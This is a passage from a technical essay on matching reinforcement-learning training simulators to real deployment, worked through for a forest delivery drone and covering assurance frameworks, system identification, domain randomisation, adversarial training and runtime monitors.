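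The threshold should come from a hazard. The forest drone that Senczyszyn and colleagues analysed may fly at up to 15 metres per second and has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The following example uses those two limits, but its other figures are invented. Suppose the engineers require the policy to stay at least 0.5 metres away in simulation. This leaves 0.25 metres for the simulator's errors, and they allot 0.10 metres to errors in physics and 0.15 metres to timing.

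If the simulated acceleration is wrong by a constant amount a, the simulated position is wrong after t seconds by

½ · a · t²

With a = 0.2 m/s², the error is 0.1 metres after one second and 0.4 metres after two. A threshold of 0.2 m/s² therefore fits the allotment only if the policy notices and corrects its drift within about a second. The rewritten requirement might read:

> In winds of 0 to 10 m/s and with parcels of 0 to 2 kg, the simulator's predicted acceleration for the next control step (0.02 s) shall be within 0.2 m/s² of the measured acceleration in at least 95% of steps. To verify this, the tester replays 40 flight logs that the simulator's builders have not used, ten from each of four wind bands, and calculates the percentage of steps within the limit for each band.

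Two engineers who run this check on the same logs will get the same answer. But the 5% of steps it exempts add up to about 40 seconds of a 13-minute flight, which is long enough to pass many trees. If the simulator is least accurate in the disturbed air beside a tree, it can pass the test and still be wrong where accuracy matters most. The engineers should therefore calculate the percentage separately for steps close to an obstacle, and set a second, looser limit that nearly every step has to meet.

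The engineers also need a limit on the simulator's error over longer runs. Singh's experiments with a legged robot showed that the simulator with the smaller one-step error can have the larger error after two seconds. For the drone, the engineers could start the simulator from a recorded state, run it for one second on the recorded commands, and require the simulated drone's position to be within 0.1 metres of the real drone's.

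### A worked set for a delivery drone

A requirement on prediction error covers only part of the match between the training and deployment environments. The table lists a fuller set of requirements for the forest drone, again with illustrative figures, and links each one to one of the three hazards in the drone's analysis.

| Subject | Requirement | Verification | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | In at least 10% of training episodes, the wind rises in flight from below 10 m/s to between 10 and 14 m/s; in a fifth of those, the air is below 0 °C | Count episodes in the training logs | The drone can't recover from an excessive manoeuvre |
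| Prediction error | At most 0.2 m/s² in 95% of steps and 1 m/s² in 99.9%, in each wind band and separately within 2 m of obstacles | Replay flight logs that the builders have not used | The drone comes too close to an obstacle |
| Sensor timing | 20 range-sensor frames per second; median and 99th-percentile delays within 10 ms of the real drone's | Measure both on a test bench and in the simulator | The drone comes too close to an obstacle |
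| Known defects | Each known difference from the real drone has an entry stating when it matters and which test or operating limit deals with it | Compare the list with the discrepancies in the flight logs | Depends on the defect; for battery ageing, the drone does not reach its destination |
| Revalidation | Engineers repeat the checks after any listed change and before the next delivery | Compare the dates of changes and test reports | All three |

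The coverage requirement includes winds above the drone's limit of 10 metres per second because the wind can rise after take-off. At 14 metres per second, a drone that flies at 15 metres per second through the air advances at only 1 metre per second against the wind. Getting home from 6 kilometres away would take 100 minutes, but the battery lasts 30. The policy has to learn to land somewhere safe instead, so the simulator needs places to land as well as strong winds.

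The clause about cold air covers strong wind below freezing. The drone's domain excludes this combination, but the drone can still encounter it if the wind rises on a cold day. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) found that the failure rates of conventionally trained drone-landing policies increased by up to 60% when several disturbances occurred together.

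The engineers should measure how much the drone actually flew in strong wind during training. If it crashes in many episodes before the wind rises, the agent gets much less practice in strong wind than the settings file implies. No formula gives the right share of strong-wind episodes, so the engineers would start with 10% and adjust it after measuring how well the policy performs in winds of 10 to 14 metres per second.

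Wiesbrock's probabilistic domain model, used as a requirements document, works well for measuring how often the drone will fail in normal service, but less well for training, because winds above the limit are rare in service and would also be rare in a sample drawn from the model.

Strong winds also make the prediction requirement hard to check. A drone that stays within its wind limit produces few logs above 10 metres per second, so the engineers would need a wind tunnel or test flights over a closed site to check the simulator's accuracy there. Without these tests, a simulator could meet the coverage requirement by setting the wind to 14 metres per second while pushing the drone with only the force of a breeze.

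The 10 milliseconds for sensor timing come from the remaining allotment, since the drone travels 0.15 metres in that time at 15 metres per second. The frame rate also matters. At 20 frames per second, a reading on the real drone can be 50 milliseconds old before the next one arrives. If the simulator delivered 50 frames per second, its oldest reading would be 20 milliseconds old, and the drone would travel 0.45 metres in the extra 30 milliseconds, which is more than the entire allowance. The allowance also doesn't cover errors in the range sensor itself, so a real project would need a larger simulated margin or a lower speed near trees.

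Units need the same care here as in the operating domain, because a delay requirement written in frames changes meaning when the sensor's frame rate changes. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose tests with sensor delays of zero to five frames. At 100 frames per second, a five-frame delay lasts 50 milliseconds, and the drone travels 0.75 metres in that time. At 10 frames per second, the same delay lasts half a second, and the drone travels 7.5 metres.

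A reviewer can check that every discrepancy above the threshold in the flight logs has an entry in the list of known defects, and that every entry leads to a test, a repair or an operating limit, but nobody can verify that the list is complete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions drone simulators that model movement well but leave out battery ageing. An entry for this defect might record that it matters on flights longer than 20 minutes with batteries more than a year old, and limit such batteries to shorter routes.

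The changes that trigger revalidation should include retraining the policy, a new simulator version, and new hardware or firmware on the drone. Even parts that seem minor should count, since a propeller that produces 3% more thrust than the simulated one adds about 0.3 m/s² to a hovering drone's acceleration, which alone exceeds the limit of 0.2 m/s². Changes in the surroundings should also trigger revalidation. For example, if the drone's specified domain has winds above 8 m/s on 6% of days but a year of measurements shows 12%, earlier test results are based on a mix of conditions that no longer applies. Monitors on the drone can detect some of these changes.

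If the simulator's builders can't reach a threshold, the engineers can have the drone fly more slowly near obstacles or keep farther away from them, then recalculate the threshold. An operator who already has a safe policy in service may not need a fidelity threshold. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) certify each new policy with data collected while the safe one operates. A poor simulator increases the amount of data needed but does not weaken the guarantee.

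### The requirements' place in an assurance case

Requirements like these support an assurance case, also called a safety case. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) presents an early assurance case for reinforcement learning in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. Rectangles hold claims, parallelograms explain how smaller claims support a larger one, and rounded boxes give the context a claim relies on.

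Bragg and Habli's top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Four other claims support it: that the system's present configuration is safe, that it can change its behaviour safely as it learns, that it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state, and that this state is itself safe. The environment appears in a context box beside the top claim. A context box supplies a definition, so the diagram has no claim that the training environment matches the real one and no place for evidence that it does. Bragg and Habli were mainly concerned with systems that keep learning in operation, where the two environments are the same. None of the seven open challenges they list concerns a simulator.

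Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, give the training environment a larger role. They adapt AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for systems that learn from labelled examples. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

| Stage | What the engineers do | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Describe the system and its operating environment, and decide which safety requirements fall to the learned component | Safety requirements for the component |
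| 2. Safety requirements | Put these into terms that developers can build and test against | Reinforcement learning safety requirements |
| 3. Data management | Decide what the training data or simulator must provide, and plan training and testing | Data requirements with a justification; training, internal test and verification plans |
| 4. Model learning | Design the reward, train candidate policies and choose the best | Policy, development log, internal test results |
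| 5. Model verification | Have an independent team test the chosen policy | Verification results and log |
| 6. Model deployment | Put the policy into the full system and run operational scenarios | Integration results, log of erroneous behaviour |

Each stage also produces part of the assurance case, and engineers who find a requirement unmet go back to an earlier stage. The second stage differs from ordinary machine learning because a policy's safety requirements have to describe whole sequences of behaviour, and often repeat the requirements for the complete system. For a pedestrian detector, by contrast, an engineer can translate a safety requirement into acceptable rates of missed and false detections.

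Requirements for the training environment belong to the third stage. The AMLAS data requirements cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same four properties to simulators.

*Relevance* is how well the data match the operating domain. For a camera system, this may mean collecting the training images with the same model of camera that the product will use. For a simulator, it means that the policy's simulated inputs match those of the deployed system, which the drone's timing requirement addresses. *Accuracy* means correct labels in a set of images. In a simulator, it means reproducing the real dynamics, so the drone's limit on prediction error is an accuracy requirement.

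*Completeness* means coverage, in a simulator or a set of images. An outdoor security camera, for example, needs training images from both day and night. *Balance* concerns the proportions of different cases, and it is the hardest requirement to apply to reinforcement learning. An engineer can count the images in a collection before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the agent's behaviour helps determine which states it visits. Imrie and colleagues address balance in the training plan, which should encourage the agent to explore and to revisit states where appropriate. They acknowledge that the reward, which engineers don't design until the next stage, also affects exploration, and they leave this overlap to future work. Until someone resolves it, the safest course is to measure balance from the logs after training, as in the drone's coverage requirement.

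Developers usually split labelled data into separate sets for training and testing. A simulator generates data on demand, so AMLAS-RL uses three plans instead. The training plan specifies the simulator, how episodes start and end, and how the team will track progress. Developers use the internal test plan to choose among candidate policies. A separate team writes the verification plan to find out when the policy fails. The developers can't see this plan while they work, because they might otherwise tune the policy to its tests.

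### What the vehicle example tested

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated wheeled vehicle that carries goods past an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, which represent hazards such as radiation that could damage the load. The vehicle has 48 range sensors and enough energy for 250 timesteps. It must reach its goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.

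The third requirement, that the vehicle not collide "on any mission with probability of 0.1", is worded ambiguously. Taken literally, it could mean that the vehicle avoids the obstacle in one mission out of ten, but the intended meaning is evidently a collision rate of at most 10%.

The developers trained a policy with the obstacle, zones and goal at random positions, and tested it in 1,000 further trials. It met all three limits, so they passed it to the verification team. That team ran 500 trials of the same general kind and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle:

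| | Limit | Internal test | General verification | Starts near obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails two of them near an obstacle, and they advise returning to the third stage to reconsider the plans. This result is a good argument for the separate verification plan, because the developers' own random trials showed no sign of the weakness.

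These figures do not settle whether the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. With 500 trials, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to 65%. A vehicle with a true rate of 59%, which violates the requirement, would pass the developers' 1,000-trial test about one time in four. The failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain, since 57.6% of 250 trials is compatible with rates from about 51% to 64%. If the true rate is 60.8%, the engineers would need at least about 10,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%. They could run that many because simulated trials take few resources, but the requirement would first have to specify a level of confidence.

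The unsafe-zone requirement limits the vehicle to 20 timesteps in unsafe zones per mission, because longer exposure could damage the goods, but the tests report an average over missions. If the vehicle spent 5 timesteps in the zones on 85% of its missions and 75 on the other 15%, it would average 15.5 and appear to meet the requirement. To verify the requirement as written, the team would have to report how many missions exceeded 20 timesteps.

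The example also does not address whether the simulator matches reality. Imrie and colleagues assume that Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning research, captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly, so nobody had to set a threshold for accuracy or relevance. The verification team worked independently of the developers but used the same simulator, so any error in it would have affected both sets of results.

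A real version of the vehicle would need a very accurate simulator. The simulated vehicle's success rate in general verification is only 0.8 percentage points above the limit, so if the simulator overestimated success by one point, the real vehicle would fall below it. The engineers would have to show that the error is smaller than that or, probably more easily, train a better policy. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the task with a physical robot, such as the wheeled Husky, after training it in simulation. That would be the first real test of how AMLAS-RL handles a mismatch between simulation and reality.

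### SAFE-RL's questions

AMLAS-RL sets out the order of work. The SAFE-RL framework (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) consists mainly of 17 questions for the development team, organized in a tree. Goals divide into subgoals, subgoals lead to questions, and evidence nodes hold the material that supports the answers.

Environment alignment began as one of the framework's top-level goals, but Dearstyne and colleagues later made it a subgoal with a single question. The question is enough to remind a team that the training and deployment environments should match. But a general framework can't supply thresholds for a particular machine, and a team could still answer simply that its simulator is realistic. The drone's five requirements would be a better answer, with the replayed logs and bench measurements as evidence.

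Co-authors carried out two of the framework's three trial uses, and an outside expert who had already reviewed the framework carried out the third. The trials therefore show that people who know SAFE-RL can apply it to real projects, but not whether a newcomer would understand the questions in the same way or whether a team that uses them finds faults it would otherwise miss. Dearstyne and colleagues presented the work as a poster with a three-minute slot at a 2025 conference on AI engineering, and SAFE-RL is best treated as a useful checklist at an early stage.

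### Generating environments from stated goals

In another line of work, software builds the environment from the requirements, which keeps the two consistent. How much this helps with alignment depends on which parts of the environment the requirements determine.

Schwan and Glesner's *Iterative Environment Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Goal-Oriented Specification* describes software that generates the reward and the rules for ending an episode from an engineer's description of the goal. The engineer defines the goal as a region of the state space, and can split it into subgoals or add safety constraints. For a pendulum, the goal is to stand within 15 degrees of upright and turn slowly. The software gives the agent a point for entering the region and takes one away for leaving it, so the agent can't build up points by repeatedly going in and out.

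With the pendulum's goal specified as a single condition, the agent succeeded in eight of ten training runs. Splitting the goal into "upright" and "slow" gave the agent more frequent rewards but worse results, because in half the runs it learned to keep the pendulum steady without getting it upright. Adding a reward for getting closer to the top and giving more weight to the position solved this. In another task, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. When Schwan and Glesner added a reward for getting horizontally closer to the goal, the car learned to stay at the bottom. A more detailed specification can therefore lead to worse behaviour, even if every added detail seems sensible.

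This method takes the physics, sensors and motors as fixed. The engineer can change the agent's reward but can't use the method to require, for example, that the simulated wind push as hard as the real wind.

*Towards Goal-based Generation of Reinforcement Learning Domain Simulations* (Liaskos, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to generate the transitions as well. Its diagrams show tasks, the order in which they can happen and the probability of each outcome. In an example about organising a work trip, an attempt to book tickets succeeds 95% of the time. Software translates the diagram into a simulator in which an agent can practise.

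The 95% is a domain assumption written where a reviewer can see it, like the 8 inches in Jackson's lift. If a travel clerk knows that bookings fail on one attempt in four, she can object before anyone trains a policy. The number may still be wrong, and Liaskos and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's suitability depends on how accurate the simulator's probabilities are. The method handles only discrete actions, so it suits office procedures better than drones. Liaskos and colleagues report no experiments with it.

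In *Environment Descriptions for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues argue that people who can't program should be able to describe an environment in a small specialised language or in ordinary prose. Ludii, a specialised language for games, already has descriptions of more than 1,200 games, some written by designers with little or no programming experience. Prose is riskier because people write ambiguously and leave things out. As a short-term solution, Soemers and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the prose into the specialised language, so that the user can inspect and correct the translation. A meteorologist could then check the wind conditions in a drone simulator without reading its code.

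*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* addresses coverage by generating many variants of one environment. An expert describes the kinds of object that can occur, builds one difficult example, and specifies the allowed changes and the conditions every variant must satisfy. A search program then makes random changes, undoes any that break a condition, and keeps a varied set. In the demonstration, a fire engine must cross an eight-by-eight grid without entering a burning square. The conditions fix its start, its goal and a water source, and require every grid to be solvable.

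The program produced six grids of increasing difficulty. An agent trained on them in order always reached the goal on the hardest one, while an agent trained only on the hardest grid never did. Across 30 random sequences of six grids, the average success rate was 10% with short training and 63% with ten times as much. The choice of variants clearly affected learning, but the fire engine has no real counterpart, so the experiment can't show whether variants that satisfy the stated conditions resemble the places where a machine will work.

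Requiring every environment to be solvable would also need care in a safety application. The requirement makes sense for the fire engine, which learns nothing useful from a grid with no way through. For the delivery drone, however, a wind of 14 metres per second can make both the delivery and the flight home impossible. A generator that counted only completed missions as solutions would discard the episodes in which the drone could learn to land early. The condition should require that some safe outcome exist, whether or not the parcel arrives.

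## Ways to meet the requirements before and after release

After engineers set a limit on a simulator's prediction error, they still have to build a simulator that stays within it. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the methods into those that reduce the reality gap, by improving the simulator or simplifying the robot, and those that train a policy to cope with the gap. After release, engineers can also let the system keep learning, confine it to conditions they have tested, or watch for signs that an assumption has failed. No single method meets all the requirements, so a project usually needs several.

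### Fitting the simulator to measurements

System identification means choosing a simulator's parameters so that its output matches recordings of the real machine. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, describe a version for legged robots called PACE. They suspend the robot so that its legs swing freely, then command all the joints to move back and forth at a steadily rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. Next they run 4,096 simulated copies of the robot with different parameters, give each copy the same commands, and score it by the average over time of

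‖ q_real − q_sim ‖²

where q is the list of joint positions. An evolutionary algorithm generates new parameters from the best copies and repeats the process, which takes 10 to 24 hours. For a robot with 12 joints it fits 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. On two of their robots the delay came out at 7.5 milliseconds.

Testing each motor separately would have given a worse simulator. On one joint of Tytan, a 52-kilogram quadruped, the fitted inertia was about four times what the researchers expected from the motor and its firmware alone.

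Policies trained with the fitted parameters worked on the real robots, even though Bjelonic and colleagues did not vary the robots' own dynamics during training. They applied the method to three main robots and ten others. One of them, ANYmal, used 32% less energy over a given distance than with earlier methods. Some of that saving may come from the reward, which included a physical model of energy losses, rather than from the better simulator.

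Fitting mainly serves the drone's requirements on prediction error and timing. It shows a match only for the recorded motions. PACE avoids contact with the ground, so it can't measure how a foot slips. Bjelonic and colleagues still vary ground friction, terrain and pushes in training. The recordings also can't separate some causes of a joint's motion. Multiplying the joint's inertia, damping and controller settings by the same factor leaves its motion unchanged, so the researchers have to know the controller settings in advance. The fit is for a robot in a particular condition, and Bjelonic and colleagues note that wear, new firmware or a changed simulator can create small mismatches again.

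If the simulator lacks a mechanism altogether, engineers can train a neural network, g, on the differences between recorded and simulated motion, and add its output to the simulator's prediction:

s_next = f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a)

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a correction of this kind for fast quadrotors. It adds the forces and torques that a standard propeller model leaves out. The correction depends on the data it was fitted to, so one fitted to flights in calm air is unreliable in a gale.

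Engineers can also rebuild a whole scene in simulation. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) turn a short video of a work table into a simulated copy, where software generates example movements for a robot arm. They tested three kinds of policy on two tasks, both in the copy and on the real arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings for each task, but success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in the copy. The size of this error is uncertain because there were only 15 real trials per policy and task, so one trial changes the real success rate by about 7 points. The policies learned by imitation, but an agent could also train in such a copy with reinforcement learning.

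Sato and colleagues assume that the scene is static and the objects are rigid. Their physics covers only the robot, the objects it moves and a flat surface. Everything else appears only in the images, so a simulated arm would pass through a lamp at the edge of the table without registering a collision. The copy may work well for a requirement on camera images but still be useless for one on collisions with the surroundings.

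### Training over a range of simulators

Domain randomisation replaces the single simulator with many. At the start of each episode, software draws the friction, mass, delay and other settings at random from ranges that the engineers have chosen. If ξ stands for one set of settings, p for the distribution they come from, and J_ξ(π) for the expected return of policy π under those settings, training looks for

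max over π of 𝔼 over ξ from p [ J_ξ(π) ]

Varying the simulator's physical parameters during training serves the coverage requirement. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) gives typical ranges for a four-legged robot. The researchers trained it in 4,096 simulated environments at once, with foot friction from 0.4 to 1.1, the mass of each link scaled by 0.8 to 1.3, a shifted centre of mass and random pushes. They still had serious trouble on the real robot until they added a neural network that models the motors. None of the listed ranges describes the motors, so varying the other quantities could not make up for the missing motor model.

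The training objective is an average over episodes, so a policy can score well overall and still fail in some conditions. Suppose one policy for a delivery vehicle scores 100 on ordinary roads and 0 on ice, while another scores 85 on both. If 10% of the training episodes have ice, the first policy averages 90 and the second averages 85, so training selects the policy that fails on ice.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found a related failure in Half-Cheetah, a standard benchmark in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to run. They scaled friction by factors of 0.1 to 0.9 and torso mass by factors of 0.5 to 1.5. Over that range, the policy trained with randomisation earned an average reward of 3,864, while one trained without it earned 5,659. The randomised policy had learned to do well at low friction but did much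 worse elsewhere. The training itself must have gone wrong, because a perfect optimiser would have found a policy with an average at least as high as that of the policy trained without randomisation. When the researchers moved the friction range to 0.5 to 1.5, randomisation gave the most robust policy. The width of the range alone would not have predicted this difference.

Training across very wide parameter ranges makes policies cautious. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second needs 6.4 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.8, but 25.5 metres if it is 0.2. If the policy can't tell how slippery the road is, it has to leave 25.5 metres on every road or accept some collisions.

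In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw this caution in a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kilograms. They trained one policy with loads of up to 20 kilograms and friction from 0.05 to 1.5. In simulation, the robot sank into a deep crouch and walked on its knees, which kept it stable across the range. They counted every attempt as a failure because they required upright walking, though the same gait might have met a requirement that the robot not fall.

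If the training ranges are too narrow, a policy can instead fail in conditions outside them. Another of their policies was trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms and friction from 0.4 to 1.2. On the real robot, it failed all five trials with a 15-kilogram load and all five on an oiled surface.

A policy can be less cautious if it can estimate the conditions it is operating in. In rapid motor adaptation, a second network estimates the relevant properties of the environment from the robot's recent motion, and the policy adjusts to the estimate. The second network learns this in simulation, where the true values are available. A vehicle could then wait until its wheels began to slip before leaving a distance of 25.5 metres, although that first slip might come too late.

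### Training against the worst case

Robust training replaces the average with a minimum:

max over π of min over ξ in U [ J_ξ(π) ]

U is the set of environments that the policy has to handle. In the example with ice, the policy that scores 85 on both roads now ranks higher, because its worst score is 85 and the other policy's is 0. For a safety requirement, engineers can replace the return with the probability of a collision and minimise its largest value over U.

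The result depends on how the designer chooses U. If U contains no ice, the policy that fails on ice again scores highest. If U contains a road so slippery that no vehicle can stay on it, every policy's worst score is near zero and the objective no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Engineers can base U on the operational design domain and add a margin for winds or loads that exceed its limits.

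A robust Markov decision process builds the minimum into every step. It gives each state and action a set of possible transition functions, U(s, a), and defines the value of a state by

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over T in U(s, a) of 𝔼_T[ V(s′) ] ]

This form makes the calculation manageable when there are few states, but it can be too pessimistic. It allows the wind to change direction at every step to whichever is worst for the drone, whereas real wind keeps roughly the same direction for a while.

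For larger problems, researchers approximate the minimum by training an adversary, a second agent that disturbs the first and earns reward when the first does badly. Vinitsky and colleagues explain why one adversary may not be enough. Suppose a robot learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on north wind, the robot learns to lean north all the time, and it may fall when the wind drops or comes from the south. They therefore trained the agent against several adversaries, drawing one at random for each run.

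The table gives average rewards over ranges of mass and friction. Domain randomisation had an advantage, because it trained on exactly those ranges, while the adversaries could only disturb the robot's commands:

| Benchmark | No disturbance | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
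| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| Ant (four legs) | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |

Training against a single adversary made almost no difference to the reward or slightly lowered it. The resulting policy also did badly when Vinitsky and colleagues replaced that adversary with one from another training run, so the training had not found the true minimum. Policies trained against three adversaries withstood the same replacement. All these results come from simulation, and the researchers left tests on real robots for later work.

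The worst case in the formula is a guarantee only if training finds it, and using a neural network as the adversary does not prove that training has found it. Engineers can also average performance over the worst few per cent of environments, as a compromise between the overall average and the minimum. This stops a good result on ordinary roads from cancelling out a failure on ice.

### Learning in the real environment

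The deployment environment contains every mechanism that the simulator's builders forgot, so learning there can fix errors that nobody has identified. But the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it doesn't know. A drone that acts 50 times a second and chooses a random command on 1% of its steps will try one about every two seconds. If one in 10,000 of these commands causes a crash, the drone will crash about once every five and a half hours of flight.

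Dai and colleagues reduce this exposure by separating data collection from learning. In simulation, they train a policy and a neural network that predicts the robot's motion. They then record about 30 minutes of data on the real robot under the new conditions and adjust the network to fit it. They continue training the policy inside the adjusted network, without using the robot again.

The robot's success rate rose from zero to 80% (four of five trials) with the 15-kilogram load, which was about four-fifths of its own weight, and to 100% (five of five) on the oiled surface. With so few trials, these results are compatible with true rates from about 28% to 99% with the load and from about 48% to 100% on the oil. The improvement is probably real, but the trials can't show that the robot is safe in either condition.

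The recordings had to contain varied behaviour. In one simulated test, a network trained on one policy's data predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed at once. Dai and colleagues then held the amount of data fixed at 40,000 steps and varied the number of policies that produced it. On a scale normalised to about 1, the final return was 0.15 with one policy, 0.42 with 50, and 0.90 with 320.

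Dai and colleagues collected data on the real robot with 20 policies, including versions saved before training had finished. This is a safety problem because engineers need the data when the existing policy fails under new conditions, and to get enough variety they have to run other policies there that may be worse. Dai and colleagues argue that their policies stayed controllable, but they leave safe data collection to future work. A tether or padded floor can protect a 19-kilogram walking robot, but there is no comparable protection for a drone flying over a street.

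Training inside the adjusted network also risks simulator exploitation. To limit this, the researchers penalized the policy where several versions of the network's prediction disagreed. In simulated tests at low friction, a moderate penalty raised the success rate from 77.6% to 93.6%, but a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 60.4%. Lengthening the imagined runs had an even larger effect. The success rate fell from 93.6% with two-second runs to 12.6% with 20-second runs, because prediction errors had more time to accumulate. A disagreement penalty failed altogether in Singh's audit of a learned simulator, so engineers have to test it in each new case.

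Learning on the real machine helps meet the prediction-error requirement when nobody can specify the physics. It doesn't show whether the new policy still works in the old conditions. A robot that has adapted to an oiled floor may walk differently on a dry one. Dai and colleagues tested each adapted policy only under the condition it had adapted to.

If the agent keeps learning after release, any test result may soon apply only to an older policy. The Center for Human-Compatible AI says that the policy, its stored data and its environment then affect one another, which makes the cause of a failure hard to trace. An operator can avoid this by freezing the policy between updates and testing each version before deploying it.

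### Restricting deployment to tested conditions

The operator can also leave the policy unchanged and use the machine only in conditions where the policy is known to work. For example, the robot with the 15-kilogram load could have carried 3 kilograms instead, which was within the range of its original training.

Speed is often the most useful thing to limit. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend starting deployment with slow, gentle movements, which make a robot less sensitive to errors in its physics, motors and sensors. They cite work in which robots transferred more reliably from simulation when they handled objects so slowly that inertia hardly mattered.

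The delivery vehicle that hit an obstacle on a wet road shows the effect. Its braking filter kept a one-metre margin but assumed a friction coefficient of 0.7 instead of 0.4, so its estimate of the stopping distance was too short by

(v² / 2g) · (1/0.4 − 1/0.7)

At 4.2 metres per second, this distance is 0.96 metres, which is less than the margin. The filter is still wrong, but the vehicle stops in time. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the vehicle would have to slow to about 1.5 metres per second.

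A speed limit therefore helps meet the requirement on known defects, because at lower speed the machine can tolerate an error that engineers can't repair. The limit is safe only if the error stays within an assumed bound, which here means that friction never falls below 0.4. It has no effect on defects that remain at low speed, such as a camera that fails to detect children. Conditions can also change after the machine sets out, so the operator needs a way to detect the change.

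### Monitoring assumptions and handing over

A runtime monitor checks the policy's assumptions while the machine is running and starts a fallback when one appears false. The fallback is usually a simpler controller for a limited task, such as stopping or landing.

Monitors check for two kinds of change. An observation monitor compares current sensor readings with those from training and raises an alarm when a reading is unlike any of them. A dynamics monitor predicts what the machine will do next and compares the prediction with what happens. If a drone has a damaged propeller, its camera images may be normal while it accelerates less than it should, so only the dynamics monitor would detect the fault. Fog would probably trigger the observation monitor first.

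Some unfamiliar readings are harmless. In *Can You Trust Your Agent?*, Haider and colleagues (2024) compared several detectors of unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning. They found it hard in practice to distinguish harmless novelties from potentially critical ones, and showed that the usual ways of scoring a detector can mislead, depending on what counts as unknown. For example, fresh snow might make every image unfamiliar to a drone without affecting its flight. A detector tested on snow scenes could score well but miss a parcel half a kilogram too heavy, because the extra weight doesn't change the images.

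Monitoring whether predicted motion is physically consistent may not help either, since that signal was no better than chance in Singh's 2026 audit of a learned simulator.

Even a well-chosen signal involves a trade-off between missed detections, false alarms and delay. Suppose the delivery drone compares its measured acceleration with the predicted value 50 times a second. In normal flight, the difference varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². A fault then adds a constant 0.5 m/s² to the difference. If the monitor judged each reading separately, with a threshold of 0.36 m/s², it would raise an alarm on almost a quarter of the readings in normal flight. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss most readings taken during the fault.

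The monitor can average its readings instead. The random part of an average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, or about 0.07 m/s² for 49 readings. This puts the threshold of 0.36 m/s² five standard deviations above normal. At most about one 13-minute flight in 90 would have a false alarm. Once all 49 readings came from after the fault, the monitor would detect it about 98% of the time.

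However, 49 readings take almost a second. In one second, an uncorrected error of 0.5 m/s² moves the drone 0.25 metres, which is the minimum distance it has to keep from a tree. Real errors also tend to persist from one reading to the next, so averaging removes less of the noise than this calculation assumes, and the monitor would need longer.

The fallback also needs time and space. If the drone flies at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 metres to stop, plus 15 metres for a one-second detection delay. Few forests have 37.5 metres of clear space. At 4 metres per second, the total is 5.6 metres. Engineers should therefore derive the speed limit from both the monitor's delay and the fallback's braking distance, because even a monitor that detects every fault can't prevent a crash if the drone is already too close to a tree to stop.

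A fallback can fail for the same reason as the policy. If the wind is stronger than the designers assumed, a fallback that flies the drone home depends on the same wrong wind speed. Landing nearby avoids that dependence but needs clear ground. If the satellite receiver is faulty, a fallback that hovers in place using satellite positions will drift with the error. To find such overlaps, engineers can list the sensors and physical values that the fallback uses and see which also appear in the assumptions that the monitor checks.

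The policy may also never have encountered a handover in training, because simulators usually lack such safeguards. The simulator should include the monitor, its delay, the fallback and a realistic number of false alarms, so that the policy can learn to resume from wherever the fallback leaves the machine. Bjelonic and colleagues do something similar on a small scale by running in their simulator the same safeguard that stops their robots' motors from pushing a joint against its end stop.

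Monitoring helps meet the requirements on known defects and on revalidation, since a persistent alarm is evidence that something has changed. The absence of alarms doesn't prove that the system is safe. To estimate how many faults the monitor misses, engineers have to introduce faults deliberately, and the estimate then applies only to the kinds of fault they thought of.

### A more exact simulator or a more tolerant policy?

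Bjelonic and colleagues make the best case for exactness. Their policies didn't have to allow for motors that the real robot doesn't have, so they could use the robot's actual dynamics efficiently. The 49 fitted numbers also have physical meanings, so an engineer can spot an implausible friction value for a joint. Testers can check the simulator against new recordings before any policy exists, whereas they can measure a policy's tolerance only after training, by running it under many conditions.

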